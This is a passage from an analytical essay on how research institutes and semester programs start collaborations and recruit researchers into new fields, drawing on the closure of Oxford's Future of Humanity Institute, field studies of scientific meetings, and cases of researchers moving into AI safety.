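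The Simons Institute made a smaller change by appointing Umesh Vazirani, one of the organisers of its 2024 quantum program, as research director for quantum computing. Simons Foundation's *Umesh Vazirani, Ph.D* lists this role alongside his chair at Berkeley and his co-directorship of the university's quantum computation centre. A research director can stay in touch with former participants and notice when there is enough new work for another program.

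This is probably cheap for the host if a university already pays most of the professor's salary. It gives the subject a lasting place in an institution that otherwise keeps changing themes. But one professor can supervise only a few students, and the host can still give the next semester to another subject.

### How institutes fail

An institute that depends on one grant can lose most of its staff when the grant ends. Preskill and Kimble lost three years of funding when DARPA changed its mind, and they had to find another agency. Waterloo was safer because it had support from a rich donor, a province and a university as well as the federal government. But after the first $50 million, its federal support came in smaller amounts for shorter periods. Research Money reported $15 million over three years from the 2014 budget, and ISED records $10 million for the two years from April 2017. More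 recently, Kleisath and Clark, in *Government of Canada invests $18.4 million in quantum research at Waterloo*, announced a five-year award, but it went to a nonprofit partner that helps with commercial work.

Most doctorates take longer than two years, so an institute that relied on two-year awards could not honestly promise a new student that the money would last until they finished.

Slow hiring is a less dramatic problem but may be more common. It can leave a well-funded institute with empty offices for years and tempt it to hire whoever is available. Waterloo seems to have resisted this temptation and missed its targets as a result.

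Institutes can also drift from their subject when they need money. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford studied humanity's long-term prospects and the risks of extinction. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence, admits in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that FHI's researchers sometimes worked on less relevant topics in the early years to satisfy funders. The reinsurance company Amlin later provided £0.9 million for research on the risks of relying on shared models in insurance. Sandberg thought the work useful but not a natural fit.

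The opposite danger is that an institute keeps going after its subject has stopped mattering. FHI avoided this by winding down its work on improving human abilities, starting in about 2010, and moving towards AI. Its relationship with its university was a much bigger problem in the end than its choice of topics.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had made a very large donation to Oxford. The first grant was enough to support a few people for three years. Sandberg, one of three researchers Bostrom hired, started in January 2006, so the lead time was probably less than a year. Martin's funding, with extensions, totaled £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012.

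The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. This made sense when it consisted of a few people writing about ethics, but it grew to about forty staff, including specialists in AI and biological risks. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, awarded it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of the money remained unspent. The faculty had limited capacity to process new appointments, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds.

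FHI's staff had complained about the university for years. By their count, it took 308 emails to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it. It was nearly impossible to make senior appointments from disciplines other than philosophy. During the pandemic, a researcher was offered money to expand a forecasting project, but the university could not easily accept it, partly because he wanted to pay outside software engineers. Every former staff member who spoke to the journalist Tom Ough believed that the faculty meant the restrictions to throttle their work. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* is the fullest account by an outsider.

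The university had complaints too. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the official email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly charges. These were small things, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The institute had also become larger than the philosophy faculty responsible for it, and most of its staff were not philosophers, so the faculty had some reason to ask why it should administer the institute.

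The faculty and FHI also valued different work. According to Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, the faculty cared about papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. This mattered less when FHI was small and had to publish conventional papers to get funding. As it got richer, it had less need to do work that the faculty would respect.

Bostrom spent little time on FHI's relationship with the university. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Cotton-Barratt didn't send the letter to the faculty, but it reached them anyway, and Bostrom thought this set the institute back by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy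 to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, which apparently annoyed the university.

The freeze did a lot of damage because FHI employed people on two- or three-year contracts. Bostrom had chosen short contracts so he could take chances on unusual candidates, and FHI offered extensions to only about 30 per cent of them. With new appointments restricted, staff left faster than he could replace them. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk back to its 2017 size. An institute whose researchers had permanent university posts would have shrunk much more slowly.

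In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an offensive email about race and intelligence that he had written in 1996. The university suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contact with his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere. He went back to work, but late that year the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

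Bostrom said that the university cited a lack of capacity to manage FHI and denied any connection with the email. Oxford hasn't contradicted him. In its public statement, it said only that it regularly reviews how it organises research, and acknowledged FHI's contribution to the field. The faculty's chair declined to be interviewed. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from FHI's side, but some of it supports the university. Sandberg agrees that the faculty was short of administrative capacity, and lists the failure to build a stable relationship with the faculty among FHI's own mistakes.

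Better management might have saved FHI, but more money would not have, because the institute couldn't spend what it had. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on very broad questions, survived in the same faculty after FHI closed. Ough describes it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand.

FHI could also have left Oxford. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Senior staff discussed moving the rest of the institute out, or transferring it to a college or to the physics faculty. They were reluctant to give up their connection to Oxford, and none of the plans succeeded. Bostrom later wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

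## What the evidence says about collaboration

Anshu, Breuckmann and Nirkhe finished their proof during a reunion in Berkeley, but they might well have finished it without one. The same doubt applies to most of the successes that program hosts and institutes report. Organisers invite people they already think are good, and those who accept usually want to work with others, so they would probably have written strong papers together anyway. This is a selection effect, a difference in results caused by who took part rather than by the program or institute.

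The best way to avoid selection effects is to randomise who meets whom. Nobody seems to have done this with a whole semester program, and founders are unlikely to choose an institute's members at random. But researchers have randomised meetings of ninety minutes and of five days. They have also studied a conference cancelled because of a hurricane and a campus that had to move its laboratories. A semester program is longer than any of these meetings but shorter than the years the laboratories spent as neighbours, so a funder has to estimate its effects from studies of shorter and longer contact.

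### Ninety minutes at Harvard

In early 2012 Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 in grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Every application needed at least two people, at least one of whom had to attend one of three evening events. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues built an experiment into these events and reported it in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017). They randomly assigned about 400 researchers to twelve rooms, four each night, with 28 to 43 people per room.

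Each researcher had a poster briefly describing a medical problem and what they needed to solve it. For 45 minutes half the room stood beside their posters while the other half walked around, and then they changed places. Everyone later received a booklet of the posters from all three nights, so the main advantage of sharing a room was the chance to talk.

Among pairs who came on the same night, 0.28 per cent of those in the same room later applied for a grant together, 75 per cent higher than the 0.16 per cent of those in different rooms.

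A group of 60 people contains 1,770 possible pairs (60 × 59 ÷ 2). About three of those pairs would apply together at a rate of 0.16 per cent, and about five at 0.28 per cent, so ninety minutes in a room would lead to about two extra joint applications.

The true effect could be much smaller or larger. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 112 per cent for the increase. For the group of 60, that means between almost no extra applications and about three. Even this interval looks too narrow, because their basic estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, so a 95 per cent interval calculated from its standard error would include zero. Only 52 pairs applied together, and 19 of them had shared a room. About 11 of those 19 would probably have applied together anyway, so the result rests on roughly eight pairs.

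Sharing a room mostly helped people who already worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or cancer. Eleven of the 19 pairs from the same room had a clinical area in common, compared with nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms. For people in different clinical areas, sharing a room made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes an evening of posters will bring two disciplines together, although pairs of an imaging specialist and a clinician seemed to benefit about as much as any others.

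Previous co-authors were about twelve percentage points more likely to apply together than other pairs, roughly a hundred times the effect of spending ninety minutes in the same room. Two-thirds of all applications included only one person from the events, so most people found their partners outside them.

A semester program might produce much higher rates than these, because participants have months to talk and organisers choose them for a shared interest. But the Harvard researchers already worked for the same university or its hospitals, money was available, and the rules required them to find a partner. People at a semester program may go home to different continents with no grant for a joint project. Boudreau and colleagues counted only applications made within about five weeks and did not look at publications. Reviewers gave applications from same-room pairs about the same scores as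 other applications.

The number of participants who can meet depends on how their visits overlap. Eighty people who all stay for a whole semester form 3,160 possible pairs. If they come in four separate groups of twenty, each for a month, only 760 pairs overlap, and the program loses about three-quarters of the possible meetings.

### Conferences that last a few days

In August 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The association had already published the program, which named about 4,200 people. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the program to look for collaborations that the cancellation had prevented. They compared the people on the 2012 program with those on the programs of the three previous years. To allow for other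 changes over time, they made the same comparison for a similar conference in the Midwest, which took place as usual.

Across both conferences, about 15.6 per cent of participants later wrote a paper with another participant in the same meeting, not counting people they had presented with. The cancellation reduced this share by about 2.4 percentage points, or 16 per cent. A simpler count suggests that political science lost about 76 pairs of co-authors. The loss was clearest among people from different institutions, with no clear change among colleagues at the same university, who could meet without a conference.

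Campos and colleagues found no detectable change in how many papers people published after the meeting was cancelled, and there were signs that some had found other co-authors instead. But when pairs from the cancelled meeting did publish together, their papers appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on a list of about 150. A conference may therefore help people find better partners without increasing how much they publish.

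The storm also prevented the job interviews that universities hold at the meeting, which could have affected who later worked together. The lost interviews probably don't explain much of the result, since about the same share of candidates found academic posts that year as in the years before and after.

Seventy-six pairs from 4,200 people is about one pair for every 55 people. The Harvard evenings produced about eight extra pairs from 402 people, or one for every 50. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on papers over several years and the second on grant applications over a few weeks. Still, a funder who pays for a short meeting should expect only a few new partnerships.

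Gordon Research Conferences are more like semester programs. Between 80 and 150 scientists spend a week at a remote site discussing a single topic, with informal activities in the afternoons. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, followed 1,254 people who attended fifteen biology conferences between 1992 and 1995. They matched each attendee with one or two researchers who had not attended but had similar topics, experience and publication records, then compared the five years before the conference with the five years after.

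People with similar records may still differ in how much they want to collaborate. Chai and Freeman tried to correct for this by predicting each researcher's attendance from distance to the venue, experience and similarity to the typical participant, then using the predictions in place of actual attendance. The correction works only if these three factors affect collaboration solely through attendance, and they probably affect it in other ways too. An experienced researcher, for example, may already have all the collaborators they need.

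With this correction, attending raised the number of joint papers with other participants by 9.4 per cent for people who had never written with any of them, and by 19.5 per cent for people who had. Chai and Freeman calculated these percentages after adding one to each person's yearly number of joint papers, so for people starting from zero, the 9.4 per cent increase means roughly one extra joint paper a year for every ten or eleven people.

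Without the correction, they estimated that attending increased newcomers' collaborations about tenfold. They think much of this was selection, since people with no collaborators at a conference go partly to find some. A host that compared its participants with people who stayed at home could easily overestimate its effect in the same way.

As with the political scientists, the conferences seem to have changed whom people worked with more than how much they collaborated. Attendees' total number of collaborations rose by only 2.1 per cent, which was not statistically significant. When Chai and Freeman pooled newcomers and existing collaborators, they found no significant effect even on joint papers between attendees, so the separate results for each group deserve some caution.

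Among attendees, researchers who had published their first paper within the previous ten years were 64 per cent more likely than senior researchers to form collaborations with other participants. Senior researchers were more likely to attend but benefited less, probably because they already knew more people.

Organisers can also influence who works together. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), a funder, runs three-day conferences called Scialog. Around 50 early-career scientists attend, along with about ten senior scientists who help with the discussions. An algorithm assigns them to small groups, taking into account their interests and how well they already know each other. At the end, they can form teams of two to four and apply for money to start a project.

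These conferences are unusually good for studying collaboration because RCSA keeps detailed records. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) uses data on which of 254 participants at four conferences knew each other beforehand, which sessions they attended and which teams they joined. The algorithm also produces many possible schedules, so researchers can compare the groups that met with groups that could just as easily have met. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026) examines teams of three and uses only the first meeting in each series, when fewer participants would have known each other.

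The pandemic let researchers compare five virtual Scialog conferences with four held in person, with 573 participants in all. Time spent together in an assigned group had a similar effect on team formation in both formats, and small groups worked best. But virtual meetings were about half as good at building a wider community. Participants were also less likely to submit proposals after virtual meetings (80 per cent) than after in-person ones (88 per cent).

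The virtual conferences also lasted two days instead of three, and participants had an extra week to write their proposals. Several of the researchers worked for RCSA, which had an interest in finding that its conferences worked. Even so, the result fits Preskill's experience with new students during the pandemic. A scheduled video call can introduce two people who should work together, but it is less useful for making the kind of acquaintances people make over dinner.

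Other organisers have tested a longer meeting more rigorously and found less benefit. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* examined "Innovation Labs", five-day meetings for early-career medical researchers. The Labs produced twelve cross-disciplinary teams, seven of which won pilot funding from the organisers, and most participants thought the meetings were worthwhile. However, the comparison with a control group did not show a clear success.

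However, participants showed only modest signs of benefit compared with researchers randomly assigned to carry on as usual. They reported more grants in only one version of the analysis, which may have been unfair to the control group because more of its members had dropped out. A program host can easily report how many teams formed and how much people enjoyed themselves, but neither shows what the same people would have done if they had stayed home.

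### Years in the same building

A permanent institute keeps people close together for years. The effect on collaboration is usually hard to isolate, since people who want to work together try to get nearby offices. The Jussieu campus in Paris was an exception because the university moved its laboratories to remove asbestos, in five waves between 1997 and 2014.

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) studied the laboratories that became neighbours as a result. The moves weren't truly random, because the organisation in charge started with laboratories that were easy to move, such as those in mathematics. But laboratories often had little notice and little say in where they went. Future neighbours had not begun to collaborate more before they moved, which suggests they had not arranged to be together.

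The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories in the same building. These pairs became 3.5 times as likely to publish together in a given year. The starting point was low, since only 0.4 per cent of all pairs on the campus published together in an average year. Joint papers by the pairs brought together were also 1.36 times as likely to be among the most cited quarter of papers in their fields.

The increase appeared only two or more years after a move. Some of this delay must have been the time needed to do and publish research, so researchers in the laboratories probably started talking much earlier. A program host that counted joint papers a year after a semester ended might miss most of what the program had achieved.

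Neighbouring laboratories benefited most when they had previously worked on different topics. Moving two laboratories together made little difference if they already used similar keywords or cited similar papers, presumably because they knew each other's work. In the Harvard experiment, by contrast, almost all the benefit went to people in the same clinical area. Cancelling the political science meeting also seems to have reduced partnerships most among people working on the same theme.

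One explanation is that two neurologists can spot a shared problem in ninety minutes, but a chemist and a physicist need many conversations to understand each other's work. If so, the long unscheduled stretches at places like the Simons Institute are most valuable when a program brings together two disciplines. A new field whose members have similar training might get much of the same benefit from a week-long conference, which is far cheaper.

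While the moves were going on, laboratories worked more with others in their new buildings, but their work with laboratories elsewhere on campus fell by more than twice as much. Catalini thinks this may be because researchers would not have chosen their new neighbours. An institute's founder can choose more carefully, but its staff may still neglect good collaborators elsewhere because there is always someone nearby to work with.

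The moves also separated 248 pairs of laboratories that had been in the same building. On average, these pairs did not become significantly less likely to publish together. This is the best evidence that a collaboration can survive after people move apart, but it has two large weaknesses. The estimate is imprecise, so a real decline could have gone undetected. Also, the greatest distance between any two laboratories in the data was about 450 metres, so separated colleagues could still meet for lunch, unlike a participant who returns from Berkeley to Copenhagen.

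Neighbours gradually came to cite more of the same papers, and this overlap shrank again after they were separated, even by these short distances. Laboratories that worked on similar topics also seem to have collaborated less after being separated, though the evidence for this is weak. People can apparently continue a joint project from separate buildings more easily than they can keep up with each other's ideas.

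### Networks and famous visitors

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) pays for the meetings of several research networks and gives them small grants. *Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (Buehler, Daley and Demes, 2024) studies CIFAR's network on gravity and cosmology, which began in the mid-1980s and had 93 members by 2022.

The control group consisted of 93 people chosen from the 26,177 who had written papers with members. Each control resembled a member in year of first publication, number of papers and number of co-authors. Both groups became more collaborative over the years, but the members developed a much denser network of joint papers. Members' papers also received more citations, about 96 each compared with 64 for the controls' papers.

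The controls were a poor comparison because they were scattered around the world and had no particular reason to know one another. CIFAR brought its members together because they were interested in the same questions, and some of the founders had already worked together. Any group of colleagues would have looked close by comparison, even if CIFAR had never paid for a meeting. Before 1987 the future members, unlike the controls, were already publishing together.

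Buehler and colleagues also matched members with controls on their whole careers, including the decades after members had joined. If the network helped members write more papers and find more co-authors, each member would have been matched with a control who was unusually productive without it, and the comparison would understate the benefit. Matching on what people had done before members joined would have avoided this.

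Buehler and colleagues kept several thousand papers with more than 1,000 authors each in their analysis, because such papers are normal in physics and astronomy. But two coauthors of such a paper may have hardly spoken to each other, and a few big projects can make a collaboration network look very dense. Buehler and Daley had also both worked at CIFAR, but had left by the time they wrote the paper.

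Forty years of meetings probably led to some important collaborations. To estimate how many, researchers would need a comparison group of people who were equally suited to working together. CIFAR chooses new networks through a competition, so the groups that narrowly lost would be a good comparison. Their members would have wanted to collaborate just as much but wouldn't have received the funding.

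Kinney (2007), in *National scientific facilities and their science impact on nonbiomedical research*, ranked American research institutions by how often other scientists cited their papers. KITP in Santa Barbara, which hosts research programs, came first. The ranking used the h index, the largest number h for which an institution has h papers with at least h citations each. KITP had published 972 papers between 1990 and 1998, and its h index was 103.

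Large institutions tend to have a higher h index simply because they publish more. For big collections of papers, it grows roughly in line with the number of papers, N, raised to the power 0.4. Kinney therefore divided by that amount:

impact index = h ÷ N^0.4 = 103 ÷ 972^0.4 = 103 ÷ 15.67 ≈ 6.57

Kinney gives the result as 6.56, presumably because of rounding. Berkeley's astronomy department came second among the institutions in the same table, with 6.30, and Harvard scored 6.15 over a longer period. KITP concluded in its newsletter that it was better at creating an environment for significant research than any other nonbiomedical facility in the United States, and therefore probably in the world.

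Part of KITP's lead comes from its subject. Physicists and astronomers cite each other more than mathematicians and engineers do, and Harvard's score includes all of these fields. Kinney warned against comparing single-discipline institutes with broader institutions. But the subject doesn't explain the whole lead, since 972 papers with the average score for American physics departments, 4.01, would have an h index of only about 63.

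The rest of the lead could easily be a selection effect. Many of the authors were visitors with posts elsewhere, as Kinney noted in a footnote. KITP invited people who were likely to write influential papers, and any they wrote during a visit counted towards its score. KITP would have scored well even if the visits had made no difference to anyone's work.

The index also leaves out some of what KITP may have achieved, because visitors often publish their results after they return home, and KITP gets no credit if they list only their university. The institute has said that this makes its performance hard to assess. The index could therefore give KITP too much credit for some papers while omitting others.

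A better test would compare visitors with people who accepted an invitation and then could not come. The organisers would have thought equally well of both groups, and a sick parent or a visa problem has little to do with the quality of someone's research. Chai and Freeman originally planned a similar comparison for the Gordon conferences, using people who had been accepted but did not attend, but they could not get the data because of the organisers' privacy concerns.

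Permanent institutes need the same scrutiny. An institute that hires well will publish good papers, but its researchers might have written some of them elsewhere. Funders need to know how much better the same people do there than they would have done in an ordinary university department. Neither citation counts nor diagrams of who has published with whom measure that difference.

### Starting collaborations and keeping them going

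The evidence that meetings start collaborations is fairly good. The Harvard experiment, the cancelled conference and the Paris moves have different weaknesses, but in all three, people were more likely to work together when they had a chance to meet, though any particular pair remained unlikely to do so. A semester program probably does better than a short meeting because its participants have much longer to talk, but we can only guess how much better.

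There is little evidence that meetings increase the total amount of research. Political scientists who missed their conference published about as much as before, and biologists who went to theirs had about as many collaborations overall as those who didn't. This may not matter much for a new field. If a physicist starts working with a computer scientist on quantum computers instead of with another physicist on something else, the new field gains even though the total number of papers stays the same.

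There is less evidence on keeping collaborations going, but it suggests that people do not need to stay in the same place. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* follows scientists who served together on panels that review applications to the US National Institutes of Health. They cited each other more often for up to ten years afterwards, and the effect was larger for those who had met more often. Citing someone is much easier than running a project with them, but the finding suggests that a reunion or a second visit is worth paying for.

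Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, draws a similar conclusion from Catalini's study and others. He thinks physical closeness is very important for starting and strengthening a relationship, but much less important once people know each other well. If he is right, a semester program followed by regular short meetings could do much of what a permanent institute does for collaboration, at a much lower cost. The institute's stronger advantages would be its students, its equipment and its ability to employ people.

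This depends on people continuing to work on the subject after they go home. The biologists at the Gordon conferences were going to stay in biology, and the Paris laboratories kept their staff and budgets. But a visitor to a program in a new field may have no colleagues or grant in the subject at home.

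## How each form recruits people into a field

An institute can hire researchers who already work in its field, train students and postdocs, or attract senior researchers from other subjects. The last two make the field larger, while hiring from within the field only moves its members around. Training is slow, since a new doctoral student may need ten years to become a senior researcher. A professor from a neighbouring subject already knows how to choose problems and supervise students, and may be doing useful work within months.

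### Who counts as a recruit

Daniel Murfet's career includes two of these kinds of recruitment. Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a small nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to AI safety. That move brought a new senior researcher into the field. In 2026 Murfet helped found Resolution, a larger institute based in Berkeley. Its other founders came from Timaeus and the British government's AI Security Institute, so Resolution started with people who already worked in AI safety.

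Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that hiring them may worsen the shortage for other groups. They don't plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring. They argue that people in one building can share ideas all the time, while separate groups may do so only every six months. Working together could make the researchers Resolution hires more productive, but their former employers would still have to replace them.

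The Canadian network on gravity and cosmology mostly chose established researchers at first. Buehler and colleagues report that experts moved to Canadian universities from Princeton, Stanford and Cambridge in the early years, while later members joined without moving. Each arrival gave Canada a senior researcher but added much less to cosmology as a whole, because most of these people presumably already worked on similar questions. Some may have changed direction, since the network brought together cosmology, particle physics and gravitational theory, which had little to do with one another at the time.

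Program hosts also recruit from within their fields when they fill their few permanent posts. Berkeley hired Luca Trevisan, a complexity theorist, from Stanford to help lead the Simons Institute, according to Berkeley News' *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute*.

Permanent institutes are better placed to train junior researchers, and some report where those researchers go next, as Caltech did for its postdocs. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research group at Berkeley, has published a similar but much smaller record. CHAI's *Progress Report* says four students finished doctorates in the year to April 2023 and went to DeepMind, Berkeley's AI research laboratory, Carnegie Mellon and a new AI safety company. These were first jobs, so they don't show whether the graduates stayed in the field.

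Short programs can also introduce junior researchers to a subject. PIBBSS runs a three-month summer fellowship that pairs doctoral students and postdocs who study subjects such as natural and social systems with mentors in AI safety. The fellows still need someone to employ or supervise them in the autumn.

### How a visitor changes subject

Visiting a semester program is usually only one of several steps a professor has to take before the new field gains much. First they need a sabbatical or other leave. During the visit they have to find a problem that suits their skills, and they may begin a paper with someone who knows the field. Back home, they might give a student a related topic. If the student does well and a grant comes through, the professor may keep working on the subject for years.

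Potential recruits can drop out at any point. Some never come because of teaching or family commitments. Others attend the tutorials and enjoy the conversations but never find a question they are well placed to answer. A visitor who spends the first month of a four-month program learning the basics has only three months left to find one.

Visitors probably abandon many of the papers they begin during a visit once they return home to a backlog of other work. Even a finished paper may not lead to more work in the new field, since the professor's existing grants and students are tied to the old subject. Supervising a doctoral student in the new field is a better sign of lasting change than a paper, because it gives the professor a reason to follow the subject for several years. But the student takes a risk, since the department may not know how to judge the work and future employers may not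 want it.

Hosts such as the Simons Institute publish visitor counts, which don't measure how many people joined the field. The best information comes from individual cases.

### Scott Aaronson's leave

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had spent about two decades on quantum computing. He had known of concerns about dangerous AI since around 2005, but couldn't see what anyone could usefully do about them. When some readers of his blog asked what would persuade him to work on AI safety, he replied that, more than money, he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and could approach in an unusual way.

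Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and asked Aaronson whether he was serious. In June 2022, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he would take a year's leave to work at the company. He would stay mostly in Texas for family reasons, keep 30 per cent of his time for his quantum research centre and students, and return to quantum computing afterwards. The university lost a teacher for its quantum information course that year.

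Aaronson's move into AI safety was easier because a former student, Paul Christiano, had made it first. Christiano had worked with Aaronson as an undergraduate at MIT, then worked part-time on AI safety while doing a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley under Umesh Vazirani. He went on to help start OpenAI's safety group. He also brought ideas into AI safety from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, such as the question of how a weak agent can check the work of a much stronger one. By 2022 Aaronson could therefore find safety researchers who already knew complexity theory and were, he thought, even keener on it than he was.

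Aaronson produced his best-known result within about six months of starting, before ChatGPT came out. A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random. He worked out how to replace some of this randomness with numbers that look random but depend on a secret key. The model's probabilities stay the same, so the writing is no worse, but anyone with the key can detect a statistical signal that the text came from the model. OpenAI never deployed this watermark, but Aaronson says Google DeepMind has since deployed something very similar in its Gemini models.

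Aaronson's leave grew to two years. Just before it ended, both of the people who had recruited him resigned, and OpenAI split up his team. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that avoiding AI safety for 15 years now looked like a huge mistake. He planned to turn part of his academic work towards it, recruit students and apply for grants.

In April 2025, most of a year after his leave was due to end, Aaronson announced in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that Open Philanthropy had given him a large grant to build a group in Austin. Two doctoral students and several undergraduates there were already working on the subject. A less determined professor, or one with less hope of a grant, might have given up by then.

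In a talk reproduced in his *Archive for December, 2025*, Aaronson said he was looking for more doctoral students and one or more postdocs. He still described himself as "moonlighting" in AI safety. His main difficulty was finding good problems for a theorist, as he had said before he started, and he had no systematic way to find them. He invited safety researchers to send him some.

Aaronson went much further than most visitors are likely to. He had two years rather than a semester, a permanent job to return to, and a famous blog that brought him to OpenAI's attention. We also know about him because he writes in public. Someone who spent a sabbatical on AI safety, made no progress and returned to quantum computing probably wouldn't have announced it.

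Still, a permanent institute would have had trouble hiring him. He had family reasons to stay in Texas, and he wrote that he expected always to be an academic first. He never wanted a job where he had to speak for an organisation instead of himself. He would not have joined the field if it had offered only full-time posts in Berkeley.

### Taking a job at an institute

Joining an institute takes a bigger initial commitment than joining a semester-long program. The institute offers a salary and colleagues who work on the same subject every day, so a recruit doesn't need to win a grant or persuade a sceptical department first. But the recruit may have to give up tenure, move house and trust that the institute will last. Someone who has left pure mathematics for several years may also find it hard to go back.

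Money can reduce the risk. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) awarded Resolution $160 million, including $52 million that depends partly on how well its hiring goes. Resolution says it pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer, though it can't match the equity that the leading AI companies give their staff. But good pay doesn't provide the security of tenure, as the researchers at FHI found when their contracts ran out.

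A trial period reduces the risk for both sides. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in Berkeley in 2021, offers year-round visiting posts that typically last ten weeks. According to ARC, most of its team joined this way, and people who apply directly for permanent jobs must meet a much higher standard. Ten weeks fits into a university summer, so a professor could try the work without taking a sabbatical.

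ARC mostly wants people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, and doesn't require experience of machine learning. It can do this because its researchers turn safety questions into mathematical problems. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a visitor trained in statistical physics, describes one of them. Suppose a company wants to know that an AI system will cause a catastrophe on fewer than one in 10³⁰ inputs. Nobody can run that many tests. But if researchers understood the system well enough to show that a catastrophe needs three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, they could multiply:

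10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

Finding such conditions inside a real neural network is the hard part, and ARC's researchers practise on much smaller problems. They gave the visitor a few that suited a statistical physicist. The visitor was there for only two weeks but hoped to keep thinking about them afterwards. Aaronson was looking for this help, and a semester program could offer it too if its organisers prepared a list of problems before anyone arrived.

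ARC's hiring page doesn't report how many visitors stay or what the others do next. ARC's recruits aren't necessarily senior. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes two ARC researchers, Eric Neyman and George Robinson, who were doctoral students before they joined. Robinson specialised in algebraic number theory at Oxford. Both enlarged the field as junior researchers from other subjects.

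### A fellowship for philosophers

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran something closer to a semester program, hosting a dozen academic philosophers for seven months. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* explains that the center invited philosophers because researchers were using terms that nobody had defined well, and philosophers are trained to deal with unclear concepts. The guest speakers included both well-known philosophers and AI researchers from DeepMind, Berkeley and Cambridge.

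The fellows wrote 21 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety (2023). They also started three workshops at leading philosophy conferences, two books, and a special journal issue that attracted more than 30 submissions. Some of their papers appeared in ordinary philosophy journals, which must have made the work easier to justify to a philosophy department. The special issue gave other philosophers a reason to try the subject without joining the fellowship.

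Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000. That is about $119,000 for each of the twelve fellows, but this funder's cost per fellow was lower because the grant also paid for a technical workshop and competition prizes.

The fellowship was open to doctoral students, postdocs and professors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. Its twelve recruits included both junior and senior researchers.

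The center's review of the year counts papers and workshops but doesn't track fellows' later careers. At least three fellows have held posts at the University of Hong Kong. Simon Goldstein worked on philosophical logic before turning to AI. He is now an associate professor there and, according to Forethought's *Simon Goldstein*, studies which economic and legal institutions would suit a future with advanced AI. Nate Sharadin was already an assistant professor during his fellowship, according to a University of Hong Kong staff page. Frank Hong combined a fellowship at the center with a postdoc at the university's AI&Humanity Lab.

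Goldstein's change of subject looks lasting, but the fellowship wasn't the only cause of what happened in Hong Kong. Herman Cappelen explains in *Philosophy of AI* that he founded the lab with a large grant from the university. He also directs a new master's program in AI, ethics and society. The university clearly wanted philosophers who worked on AI. Some of the fellows might have moved towards the subject anyway, and the Center for AI Safety presumably chose people who were already interested.

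### Added senior-years

A funder can compare these routes by estimating how much senior work each one adds to the field. An added senior-year is one year of full-time senior work that the field would not otherwise have had. For a program that invites outside seniors, meaning senior researchers from other fields with useful skills, the estimate is:

added senior-years = n × p × s × T

Here n is the number of senior researchers invited from outside the field, p is the share of them who change subject because of the program, s is the share of their working time that those who change then give to the new field, and T is the number of years they continue to do so.

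Suppose a program invites 20 outside seniors. Ten come, five of those write a paper on the new subject, three find a student to work on it, and two make a lasting change. So p is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. If those two spend half their time on the field for five years, the program adds:

20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 5 senior-years

An institute would add the same amount by hiring one senior researcher from outside the field full-time for five years, but it would add nothing by hiring someone who already worked in the field full-time.

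These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much recruitment depends on what happens after the visit. If all five people who wrote a paper made a lasting change, p would rise to 0.25 and the total to 12.5. The organisers would have to invite 50 people to get the same result by sending more invitations. Paying for a student or a return visit is probably cheaper.

Selection effects also make the share p easy to overestimate. If one of the two people who changed subject would have done so without the program, the total falls to 2.5.

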